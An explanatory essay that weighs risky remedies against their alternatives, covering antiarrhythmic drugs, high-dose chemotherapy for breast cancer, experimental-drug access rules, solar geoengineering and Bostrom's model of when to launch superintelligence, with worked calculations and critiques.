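The fear of sudden death probably made the drugs seem more beneficial than they could have been. Suppose that 4 of every 100 patients would have died during the trial without the drugs. This number is invented, but most heart attack survivors did live through a period that short. Even a drug that prevented all four deaths would justify an added risk of at most 4 percentage points. At a death rate 2.5 times as high, 10 of every 100 patients would have died on the drugs.

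The mistake had other causes besides a grave prognosis. Holman, who disputes the usual account, attributes much of it to drug companies' financial interests and considers it a case of massive sponsorship bias. If he is right, the episode is weaker evidence against biological reasoning but still a strong reason for independent trials.

Doctors may then have overreacted to CAST. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* criticizes guidelines for warning against drugs like flecainide in many kinds of heart disease that the trial never studied. Most of the trial's patients had recently had a heart attack, and few had received the procedures that now restore blood flow to the heart. Some patients today may therefore be going without a useful drug.

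### Transplants for breast cancer

In the 1990s, thousands of women with breast cancer received chemotherapy at doses that would normally destroy their bone marrow. Doctors collected blood-forming cells from each woman beforehand and returned them afterward so that her marrow could recover. Ordinary doses shrank many tumors, so much larger doses seemed likely to work better. Women with advanced cancer had few alternatives and good reason to hope so.

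Some of the early evidence came from patients who would probably have done well anyway. *High-dose chemotherapy of metastatic breast cancer*, a 1997 article, cites a study by Antman and colleagues of women whose cancer was already responding to standard doses. These women could be expected to live longer than average with or without a transplant. The article's tone was optimistic, and it suggested that the first randomized trials had brought the field to "the end of the beginning".

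Later large trials found no survival benefit in women whose cancer had not spread to distant organs, except a marginal one in certain subgroups, as Al-Share, Assad and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Role of High-Dose Adjuvant Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation*. The treatment could also be dangerous. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2012) set out to combine the trials in *High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation*, they counted new cancers and deaths from the treatment as well as survival.

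If a treatment is no better than the standard one, no added risk is worth taking, however bad the prognosis. Doctors could tell from the women's prognosis how much a successful treatment would be worth to the women, but not whether this one would succeed.

Al-Share and colleagues think the question is still open because the trials mixed different types of breast cancer. They looked back at women with one aggressive type who had transplants at their hospital between 1995 and 2001. They may be right that some of these women benefited. But a review of past patients has the same weakness as the early studies, because women fit enough for a transplant might have outlived other patients even without one.

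### Expanded access and the right to try

Most seriously ill patients who want an experimental drug outside a trial have to ask for it individually. One of the two legal routes in the United States is *expanded access*, also called compassionate use, in which the FDA reviews each request. According to *Let It Grow*, a summary of the rules by the law firm AGG, the patient must have a serious or life-threatening condition and no comparable alternative, and the possible benefit must justify the risk.

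The Right to Try Act, which President Trump signed in May 2018, lets a patient with a life-threatening disease take an unapproved drug without the FDA's review if the company agrees to provide it. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* explains that the drug must still be in active development and either in a trial of its effectiveness or awaiting the FDA's decision, and that the FDA must not have put it on hold.

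Few companies have used the newer route. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 21 drugs from the act's signing to the end of 2024. The FDA doesn't publish the number of patients, so each drug could have gone to one patient or many. In a May 2026 Cato Institute commentary, *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?*, even supporters of wider access complain that the law has delivered much less than its backers promised.

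Expanded access is used much more often. The FDA's *Expanded Access Submission Receipts Report* for the year to September 2020 lists 1,779 emergency requests to treat single patients, of which the agency allowed all but three. It also allowed 1,014 of 1,034 non-emergency requests. The pandemic may have raised these numbers, but in an earlier year the FDA allowed 1,603 of 1,639 requests of all kinds.

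The FDA's other main center, which handles vaccines, blood products and gene therapies, is slightly stricter. The FDA's *CBER Expanded Access Submission Receipt Reports* show that, apparently in 2023, the center allowed all 136 emergency requests and 173 of 192 others. In 2018 the center received many non-emergency requests for a single product and decided that the risks were unreasonable or that it knew too little to judge, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data Archive*.

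The FDA approves such a high share of requests that its review can't be what keeps most patients from getting experimental drugs. A more likely obstacle is that companies don't have to supply the drugs under either route. The approval rates make access look easier than it is, because a request normally reaches the FDA only after the company has agreed to it. Removing the review could not help many patients, since it stops very few, and it protects patients in the rare cases where the FDA knows of a danger that they don't.

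None of these counts shows whether the patients lived longer. The Right to Try Act requires companies to report doses, patients and serious side effects to the FDA, as the FDA's *Right to Try* explains, but not whether the drug worked. The act also limits how the FDA can use information about patients' outcomes. A company may be more willing to supply a drug if a death won't count against it, but doctors then learn less from each patient. The WHO panel instead made collecting and sharing results a condition of access.

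### What a patient can agree to

A dying patient can reasonably accept a drug with little evidence behind it, as long as she knows how little there is. She will bear most of the risk, and she knows best how much she values a small chance of survival. The WHO panel left the final choice with the patient if she was able to make it, and otherwise with her family or community.

Her consent doesn't improve her odds, however. Many women agreed to transplants believing they had a better chance of survival than with ordinary chemotherapy. They had a right to take that risk, but trials could have given later patients a more accurate idea of what they were accepting.

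A single patient can't find out which drug works best, and neither can many patients if nobody compares their results. In the Congo, doctors compared Ebola drugs in several hundred patients and learned in less than nine months which ones to use. For every 100 patients treated afterwards, they could expect about 16 fewer deaths than if they had kept using ZMapp.

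## Is solar geoengineering a precaution or a new danger?

Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. Most research concerns spraying tiny particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 10 kilometers up. Because there is only one Earth, nobody can test solar geoengineering the way doctors test drugs.

Large volcanoes already do something similar. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw 17 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by up to 0.5°C for about a year and a half. *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that people might achieve up to 1°C of cooling by releasing roughly that much every year. They would first need about a decade to develop suitable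 aircraft, and the spraying would then cost tens of billions of dollars a year. The particles last only one to three years, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet but leave the carbon dioxide in the air, where it would continue to acidify the oceans. The cooled climate would also differ from the one that existed before warming. Rainfall would probably decrease, by different amounts in different regions, and the effects on crops and the ozone layer are uncertain.

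The status quo is dangerous too. *Solar Radiation Management*, published by the French research institute Ifri, cites a United Nations forecast that warming could peak at 2.2°C to 3.6°C this century. Warming above 1.5°C increases the risk of irreversible changes such as the melting of the polar ice sheets and the loss of the Amazon rainforest.

### Two appeals to precaution

In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, invited governments to prevent geoengineering that might affect biodiversity "until there is an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities". The decision, reproduced in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, appeals to "the precautionary approach" and exempts small studies in a controlled setting. The parties reaffirmed it in 2024. Because the decision, often called a moratorium, is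 worded as an invitation, a government that ignored it would not clearly be breaking the law.

Lili Fuhr, a critic of geoengineering, uses the precautionary principle to argue against outdoor tests as well as deployment, because nobody can fully know the effects before deployment. That is true, but nobody can fully know the effects of 3°C of warming beforehand either. Her argument would be stronger if it were about how much is unknown, since scientists understand how greenhouse gases affect the climate better than they understand how stratospheric particles do. The head of a research organization discussed a factor-of-two disagreement about the basic physics of the particles in an interview for *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026).

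Erbach describes the precautionary principle as forbidding an action unless it is proven to do no significant harm. That is much stricter than the European Commission's account, which requires comparing action with inaction. The stricter version would require proof that an outdoor experiment is safe before anyone could run it, but no proof that forgoing it is safe.

Supporters of research also appeal to precaution. The legal scholars Jesse Reynolds and Floor Fleurke have argued that research can be a precautionary response to climate change, since ending it would remove a possible defense against dangerous warming. Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, find it odd that people use the principle against research, because precaution is usually a reason to do more research. They also point out that opponents mostly fear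 the political effects of research, whereas lawyers have traditionally applied the principle to direct physical risks. Their funding came partly from a project on how to do such research responsibly, but the distinction is useful.

The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols has argued that a measure can't be a precaution against one catastrophe if it threatens another. This is a reasonable limit on what to call a precaution. But if warming also threatens catastrophe, people still have to decide which threat is worse.

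### Would cooling save lives?

Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, tried to compare the two threats by counting deaths. They used a climate model to simulate a world with twice as much carbon dioxide, and the same world with sunlight reduced by 1.7 percent. The dimming removed 2.2°C of the 2.5°C of warming. They then estimated deaths from heat and cold in 24,378 regions, using records of temperature and mortality from 40 countries. They took population and income from a standard scenario for 2080 with 11.7 billion people.

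In this scenario, each degree of cooling would prevent just over 400,000 deaths a year, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range from 1.2 million extra deaths to 2.7 million fewer. The effect also varies by place, because cooling prevents deaths from heat but causes deaths from cold. Each degree would lower yearly deaths by 4 per 100,000 people in Delhi and raise them by 14 per 100,000 in Boston. About 65 percent of the world's population would face a lower death rate and 35 percent a higher one.

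Harding and colleagues compare this benefit with an earlier estimate that the particles used to produce a degree of cooling in 2040 would cause about 26,000 extra deaths a year, through air pollution and through skin cancer from a thinner ozone layer. That is 0.3 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about 4 prevented, so the central estimate of the benefit is about 13 times the central estimate of the harm. Yet the probability that cooling would prevent more deaths than it caused is only 61 percent. Even if the particles harmed nobody, that probability would rise only to 65 percent, because most of the uncertainty is about how temperature affects deaths.

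The size of the benefit depends on how well people cope with heat by then, and on how the planet is cooled.

| Simulation | Deaths prevented per 100,000 people a year, for each 1°C of cooling | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Dimmed sun, 2080, no rise in incomes and no adaptation to the new climate | 21 | −3 to 48 |
| Dimmed sun, 2080, higher incomes only | 10 | −7 to 29 |
| Dimmed sun, 2080, higher incomes and adaptation | 4 | −10 to 23 |
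| Particles released at four latitudes, 2050s, higher incomes and adaptation | 0.1 | −9 to 10 |

The last row comes from a different climate model, which simulates the particles instead of just dimming the sun. It shows almost no benefit in the 2050s. For the 2040s, after counting pollution and ozone loss, it gives 2 extra deaths per 100,000 for each degree of cooling. By the end of the century, when the planet would otherwise be much hotter, it gives 8 fewer. In an earlier working version of the study, Keith and Harding reported that geoengineering would prevent around 157 deaths per 100,000 by the end of the century in these simulations. That figure was for all the cooling rather than for each degree, but at 8 deaths prevented per degree, reaching it would take about 20 degrees of cooling. The assumptions about income and adaptation probably explain much of the difference.

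Even the harm from the particles is disputed. Moch and colleagues found that extra ultraviolet light would break down ozone near the ground, where people breathe it, and so prevent about 67,000 deaths a year, far more than the roughly 7,000 they expected from skin cancer and fine particles. But a United Nations panel, in *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation*, doubts this because 67,000 is a large fraction of all the deaths that ground-level ozone causes.

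The comparison by Harding and colleagues covers only deaths from temperature, air pollution and skin cancer. It leaves out floods, failed harvests, wars over the climate and the effects of stopping suddenly. They say that a favorable ratio isn't enough to justify deployment. Their result is a reason to take the possible benefits seriously, particularly for hot, poor countries, but it provides little information about catastrophe, which is mostly what both sides are worried about when they appeal to precaution.

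### What would happen if the spraying stopped?

If the aircraft stopped flying, the particles would fall out of the stratosphere and the warming they had offset would return over one or two decades. Researchers call this *termination shock*. If the particles had offset 1°C of warming, temperatures would rise by 0.5 to 1°C a decade on top of any warming already under way. The current rate is about 0.35°C a decade. If they had offset 3°C, the extra rise would be 1.5 to 3°C a decade. Baum gives the example of farmers who could no longer tell which crops to plant because the right crops for their region would change too quickly.

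A mild version of this is already happening. Sulfur from ships' fuel once brightened clouds over the oceans and offset 3 to 5 percent of the warming from greenhouse gases. Ships now burn cleaner fuel to improve air quality, so some of that warming is coming back.

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that people have overestimated the danger of a sudden stop. Everyone would have a strong motive to keep the spraying going, and if many countries could do it, no single country could end it. The shock would also take several months to begin, leaving time to restart. If a few powerful countries ran the system by agreement and kept spare equipment, it should survive all but the most extreme catastrophes. They add that the best protection is to need little geoengineering, by cutting emissions and removing carbon dioxide from the air.

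This is a good answer to the fear that a budget dispute or a single attack would set off a shock. It is less reassuring about Baum's "double catastrophe", which would begin with a disaster extreme enough to stop the spraying. It also assumes that powerful countries would cooperate for generations. Other experts remain worried, including four prominent climate scientists who warned of geoengineering's risks to the planet in a June 2026 newspaper article, *‘Termination shock’* (Pierrehumbert, Slingo and colleagues, 2026).

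### One continuing danger in place of another

Solar geoengineering replaces one state risk with another, unlike the patient's operation, which is a single transition risk. Spraying particles doesn't remove the carbon dioxide, so the need to spray remains. The important comparison is therefore between the yearly danger with spraying and without it, added up over the whole period.

Let λ be the yearly chance that warming causes a catastrophe if nobody sprays. With spraying, three dangers remain:

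- *w*, the yearly chance of catastrophe from the warming that is left
- *a*, the yearly chance of catastrophe from side effects, including conflict over the spraying
- *qd*, where *q* is the yearly chance of a lasting stop and *d* is the chance that such a stop causes a catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise.

For small risks, geoengineering makes each year safer if *w* + *a* + *qd* is less than λ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2 percent, *w* is 0.05 percent, *a* is 0.02 percent and *d* is 50 percent. If *q*, the yearly chance of a lasting stop, is 0.1 percent, the total risk with spraying is 0.12 percent a year, or about 11 percent over a century, compared with 18 percent without spraying. If *q* is 0.4 percent, the total is 0.27 percent a year, or about 24 percent over a century. Whether geoengineering is safer than warming could therefore depend on whether Parker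 and Irvine or their critics are right.

The danger also depends on how long a program runs. Erbach distinguishes a temporary program, which would hold temperatures down while countries removed carbon dioxide from the air, from one that would make up for a failure to cut emissions. The first would still last around a century, and the second would have no end date. If the chance of a lasting stop is 0.1 percent each year, the chance of at least one is about 10 percent over a century and 39 percent over five centuries. Each further rise in emissions would also increase the warming that would return after a stop.

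The result also depends on whether warming could destroy civilization. If it couldn't, λ is zero and spraying can only add to the danger. But Baum describes one way it could. When a measure that combines heat and humidity goes above 35°C, people can no longer cool themselves by sweating, and without air conditioning they die. That doesn't happen today, but in some scenarios much of the Earth's land would sometimes cross the limit.

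Solar geoengineering is less frightening than surgery in one respect, because it can be started on a small scale. Governments could begin by offsetting a tenth of a degree of warming, and if they stopped, only that tenth of a degree would return. They could also end a larger program gradually, which would spread the warming over a longer period. It would therefore be safest to discover a serious side effect early, while little warming is being offset. But the side effects of such a small program would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variations in the weather.

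### Models, small tests and deployment

People who argue about whether to "do" geoengineering may have very different activities in mind. Computer modelling releases nothing into the air. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, describes small outdoor experiments as releasing between one kilogram and one tonne of material, and intermediate ones up to 1,000 tonnes. Cooling the planet by 1°C would take roughly 17 million tonnes every year. The physical danger of a one-tonne test is close to zero, so a high added risk from deployment is no reason to forbid the test.

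Critics have two better reasons to oppose small tests. The tests require equipment, such as special aircraft and particles, which a government or company might then want to use. Hope of a technical remedy might also weaken efforts to cut emissions. In an experiment with almost 2,300 participants, learning about geoengineering changed neither people's behavior nor the climate policies they said they favored. This is somewhat reassuring about the public, but governments and oil companies have stronger motives to look for an excuse not to cut emissions.

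Supporters answer that without research, a desperate government would be more likely to deploy the technology blindly in an emergency. Both scenarios are plausible, and nobody has good estimates of how likely either is. Rules that allowed small experiments but required a new decision before each larger step would reduce both dangers. Some researchers have proposed stages like those of a clinical trial.

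The comparison with medicine is limited because small tests can show how particles form and spread, but not how years of spraying would affect the monsoon. Deployment would reveal more about such effects, but no one could observe what would have happened without it.

### The lesser-evil argument

In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. According to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), Joshua Elliott, whose program organized the event, said it was increasingly clear that "we are screwed", meaning that existing climate policy could no longer lead to a safe and fair future. Many supporters of geoengineering research similarly argue that geoengineering may be bad but unchecked warming would be worse, so people should prepare to choose the lesser evil.

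Stephen Gardiner, the philosopher who set out conditions for using maximin, is one of this argument's critics. The main objection is that the argument hides the option of cutting emissions. Helena Paul and Read, in *Geoengineering as a Response to the Climate Crisis*, describe a desperate search for any "solution" that avoids such cuts. Their complaint is an instance of the rule that a risky remedy has to be better than the best alternative, not just better than doing nothing. The complaint is especially strong here because some people who say the world has no other choice could help to provide one.

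The objection is right about the comparison, but the world could both cut emissions and cool the planet. Malm (2022), in *The Future Is the Termination Shock*, complains that geoengineering would treat the symptoms of the crisis rather than its causes, but he accepts that no other technology can lower global temperatures immediately. Even rapid cuts would leave the world with the warming it already has. So there are at least four options, shown here with invented temperatures.

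| Policy | Warming from greenhouse gases | Warming hidden by particles | Warming people experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cuts | 2°C | 0 | 2°C |
| Fast cuts and geoengineering | 2°C | 0.5°C | 1.5°C |
| Slow cuts | 3°C | 0 | 3°C |
| Slow cuts and geoengineering | 3°C | 1°C | 2°C |

Proponents of the lesser-evil argument usually compare slow emissions cuts alone with slow cuts plus geoengineering, which looks much better. But fast cuts alone would produce the same temperature, with less acidic oceans and no hidden degree of warming that might suddenly return if geoengineering stopped. The case for geoengineering is strongest when it is added to fast cuts. The worst outcome for its supporters would be if the prospect of cooling led governments to switch from fast cuts to slow ones, because the world would then face a new danger and be no cooler.

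The available options depend on who is choosing. The United States or China could do a lot to speed up emissions cuts. A small, hot country that emits very little can't, so other countries' slow cuts are part of the background risk it faces, and the lesser-evil argument is more reasonable for it. Yet in July 2025 all 54 African countries reaffirmed their support for an agreement not to use solar geoengineering, citing environmental, ethical and geopolitical risks. Many of them are among the hot, poor countries where cooling would probably prevent the most deaths. They may well be considering dangers that the mortality comparison leaves out, including dependence on a system that richer countries would control.

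### Research, companies and laws in 2026

Research on solar geoengineering is still small, with about $340 million spent worldwide between 2007 and 2025, about half of it public money, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. Britain has one of the largest public programs, with £56.8 million for 21 projects, including five small outdoor experiments, though the government says it has no plans to deploy the technology. Few outdoor tests have gone ahead. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* counts only two completed releases of stratospheric-style particles since 2008, in Russia and Britain, while public opposition ended other tests in Britain and Sweden.

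Private companies are moving faster. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American startup, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own particles, aircraft systems and monitoring. It hopes to sell the technology to governments. For this reason, the Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate* warns that geoengineering is becoming a market. A smaller American company, Make Sunsets, has released 213 balloons of sulfur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" for them. The amounts are too small to affect the climate, but Mexico announced a ban after the company launched balloons there without permission.

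A private company's profits would depend on deployment, so it has a reason to play down the risks and the alternatives. However, the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports research suggesting that rogue deployment is unlikely. Rivalry between governments may be a bigger worry. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) finds that states and companies increasingly treat solar geoengineering as a source of strategic advantage, while regulation lags behind.

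No binding international agreement deals specifically with solar geoengineering. In 2024, governments at the United Nations Environment Assembly failed to agree to set up a group of experts. In April 2026, EU governments called for full application of the precautionary principle and a moratorium on deployment. Germany funds no solar geoengineering research, and the French Academy of Sciences opposes research on specific methods because such research might make the idea seem normal. In the United States, legislators have introduced 133 bills on geoengineering or weather modification in 38 states since 2023, according to the newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026). The newsletter reports that three states have bans, while Erbach counts four. Some bans cover both experiments and deployment, so they forbid tests with negligible physical risk along with programs that could affect everyone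 on Earth.

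## Is building superintelligence like risky surgery?

A superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Some writers compare building one to playing Russian roulette with the human species. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The surgery might kill her at once, but without it she would probably live only a few more months. Bostrom thinks everyone is in a similar position. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within a few decades. A superintelligence that shared human goals might cure diseases and reverse aging, so if one is never built, people may die whom it could have saved.

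Bostrom asks only what would be best for people who already exist, an approach philosophers call *person-affecting*. He leaves future generations for later work and doesn't claim that this approach is the right one.

### Forty years against 1,400

Suppose that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence succeeds, Bostrom assumes that everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by the rate, or about 1,400 years. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

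(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success brought 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If life after success were twice as good, those limits would rise to about 99 percent and 67 percent.

In the model, launching superintelligence with a 97 percent risk of killing everyone at once raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, and the whole gain comes from the 3 percent of cases in which people survive. A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that a plan certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would get the same score. Most people would find that plan monstrous. For anyone who cares about posterity, a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse, because that plan would leave survivors who could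 have children.

Bostrom replied that saying the model shows a 97 percent risk to be acceptable could be highly misleading. The model shows only that life expectancy rises, and it leaves out how people share the gain and whether extra years lose value as lives get longer. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing technology to continue is not. That difference may explain why the commenter's plan is so repellent, but it doesn't make the original gamble more attractive.

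The result also depends on who benefits. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got the longer lives. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 0.001 percent.

Bostrom's model counts failure as death, but a third commenter feared that a superintelligence controlled by a few powerful people could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as much worse than death as success is better than it, the highest acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher risk of failure than the model suggests.

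### When to launch

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Binder models this choice by weighing the AI's risk against humanity's yearly risk of extinction, as in the earlier examples of waiting for a safer remedy. Bostrom weighs it against each person's yearly risk of death, which is much higher.

Let *m*₀ be the death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent a year, and let *m*₁ be the rate after success, 1/1,400. The AI risk starts at *p* and falls exponentially at a rate *r*. A launch at time *t* gives people an average of

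(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

years of life. The first part is the time they live while waiting. The second is their chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. This total is highest if people launch when the AI risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

or immediately if the risk is already lower than that.

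| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but a commenter noticed that his formula gives 31.)

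Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting usually saves fewer people than die in the meantime. If it falls by 90 percent a year, the system is fairly safe within two years and there is little reason to wait longer. Long waits make sense when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but steady.

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the world's population rather than the 2.5 percent used in the model. Bostrom needs the higher figure because he assumes a constant death rate, whereas real death rates are low among the young and much higher among the old. With a death rate of 0.8 percent and AI risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch would be when the risk reached about 6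 percent instead of 19 percent. Today's population would die faster as it aged, so the best threshold is probably between the two.

The risk a person should accept also depends on age. Under the same formula, someone with 10 years left would launch at a risk of 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left would wait until it fell to 13 percent. Bostrom notes that poor and sick people also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. The best date would be later if years of life beyond about 70 added little value. Bostrom rejects the idea that they do, partly because a study of hospital patients over 80 found that most would give up no more than a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

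### Discounting, quality and caution

A life expectancy of 1,400 years is less attractive to someone who cares less about the distant future. If she discounts each year by 3 percent, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years to her and 40 years are worth about 18. When the alternative is never to launch, she should launch only if the risk is below 1 − 18/33, or about 44 percent.

The next table adds Bostrom's other adjustments. The waits assume a starting risk of 50 percent.

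| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount | 44% | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good after success | 72% | 6.7 years | None |
| The same, but extra life loses value as it accumulates | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

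The last row is a form of risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom bases the level of risk aversion he uses on studies of how people value longer lives. Someone that risk-averse would accept the toss only if heads multiplied her remaining life by at least about 2.6.

Making life after success better has a limited effect on when to launch, because at some point all that matters is reaching it. With a 3 percent discount rate and AI risk falling by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below 34 percent. Discounting can also favor an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants life after success to start sooner if it is good enough.

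Bostrom concludes that these adjustments don't overturn the basic result. That is fair for the waiting times when safety research is progressing well, which change by only a few years, but less so for the choice between launching now and never launching. There, a 3 percent discount alone cuts the acceptable risk by more than half.

### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once developers have a system that could become a superintelligence. They could then test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once it is ready, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for 3.6 months, then 25 percent for another year, before progress slows again.

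Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and developers could have the system now instead of in five years. In Bostrom's model, they do best to get it now and then pause for 1.3 years before launching, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on the pause. The table shows the chance, based on his numbers, that an average person alive today will live until the launch and survive it.

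| | Launch as soon as the system is ready | Pause for 1.3 years first |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system now | 50% | 72% |
| Build it in five years | 54% | 68% |

Existing people do better when the system arrives early only if developers will pause; otherwise they do better when it arrives late. Bostrom thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could not pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead. Anyone who wants to hurry and then pause therefore has to show that rivals will agree to pause too. Even with the pause, hurrying leaves a 26 percent risk of extinction at launch, compared with 20 percent if the system arrives five years later.

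Bostrom also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is. They treat seven starting risks, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely, and they run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. If the system is ready now, they launch after an average of 1.4 years when the true starting risk is 1 percent, and after 8.9 years when it is 99 percent. Testing reduces the average risk at launch only from 23 to 21 percent, partly because Bostrom assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He stresses that even good tests are useful only if people are willing to change their plans when a system fails one.

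### Individual deaths and extinction

If only existing people count, it doesn't matter in itself whether humanity continues after them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, objected strongly to this in the discussion. He imagined a world in which everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, even though nobody alive would lose a year of life. He added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's whole future on very slim hopes of immortality.

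Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change. He concluded that their behavior is closer to caring only about existing people than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

Habryka is right about this, and the difference greatly affects timing. Another commenter reworked Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, they would launch after 11 years instead of 8 months. The risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19, and they could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

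The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want not only long and pleasant lives but also for their children to do well and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors delay but concern for aging parents favors speed, so the two may roughly cancel. But concern for parents doesn't cancel the wish for the world not to end, which also favors delay. Bostrom left that wish for a separate analysis. He defended the paper as a study of one part of morality, which people could combine with others.

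If future people count as much as existing ones, very long delays can be justified, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would use up 1 percent of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1 percentage point. But humanity would also have to survive the delay. With a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, it would almost certainly die out long before the 10 million years were over.

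The best wait for humanity is therefore much shorter, though still longer than the best wait for people alive today. The table assumes a 0.1 percent hazard rate and an AI risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Wait | People now alive who live to see the launch | AI risk at launch | Life expectancy of people now alive | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
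| None | 100% | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 years | 81% |
| 38 years | 39% | 1% | 560 years | 95% |

Waiting 9.4 years to launch superintelligence is best for people alive today, while waiting 38 years is best for humanity's survival. Compared with waiting 9.4 years, waiting 38 years shortens the lives of people alive today by about 350 years on average and raises humanity's chance of survival by 14 percentage points. Waiting 9.4 years is better than launching immediately by both measures.

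### Other ways to live longer

Surgery is a good choice only if no safer treatment would work as well. Bostrom accepts that medicine might slow aging without superintelligence, and that a longer wait would then be reasonable. In the scenario where the system is ready now and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years at today's death rates. If medicine had already cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 6.3 years. Lowering the discount rate from 3 percent to 1.5 percent as well would lengthen it to about 15 years.

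One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medicine is, although he models safety research in great detail. Others pointed to cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom replied that progress against aging has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses cryonics, even though current preservation methods might already be good enough. He also hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed up medical research, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early. These answers are reasonable, but he still gives no estimate, and the result could change a great deal if effective drugs against aging were likely within 20 years.

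### When the reward is wealth

Bostrom's limits are high because he expects AI to bring much longer lives. They would be lower if AI only made people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. According to Bostrom, Jones found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

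As a simplified example, suppose the AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year. A year of life is worth 6 units at today's income, and each year of growth adds 0.1. At first, running the AI for another year gains 0.1 and has an expected loss of 1 percent of 6, or 0.06, so the planner continues. After 40 years, a year of life is worth 10, the gain equals the expected loss, and the planner stops. The total risk of extinction over those 40 years is 33 percent.

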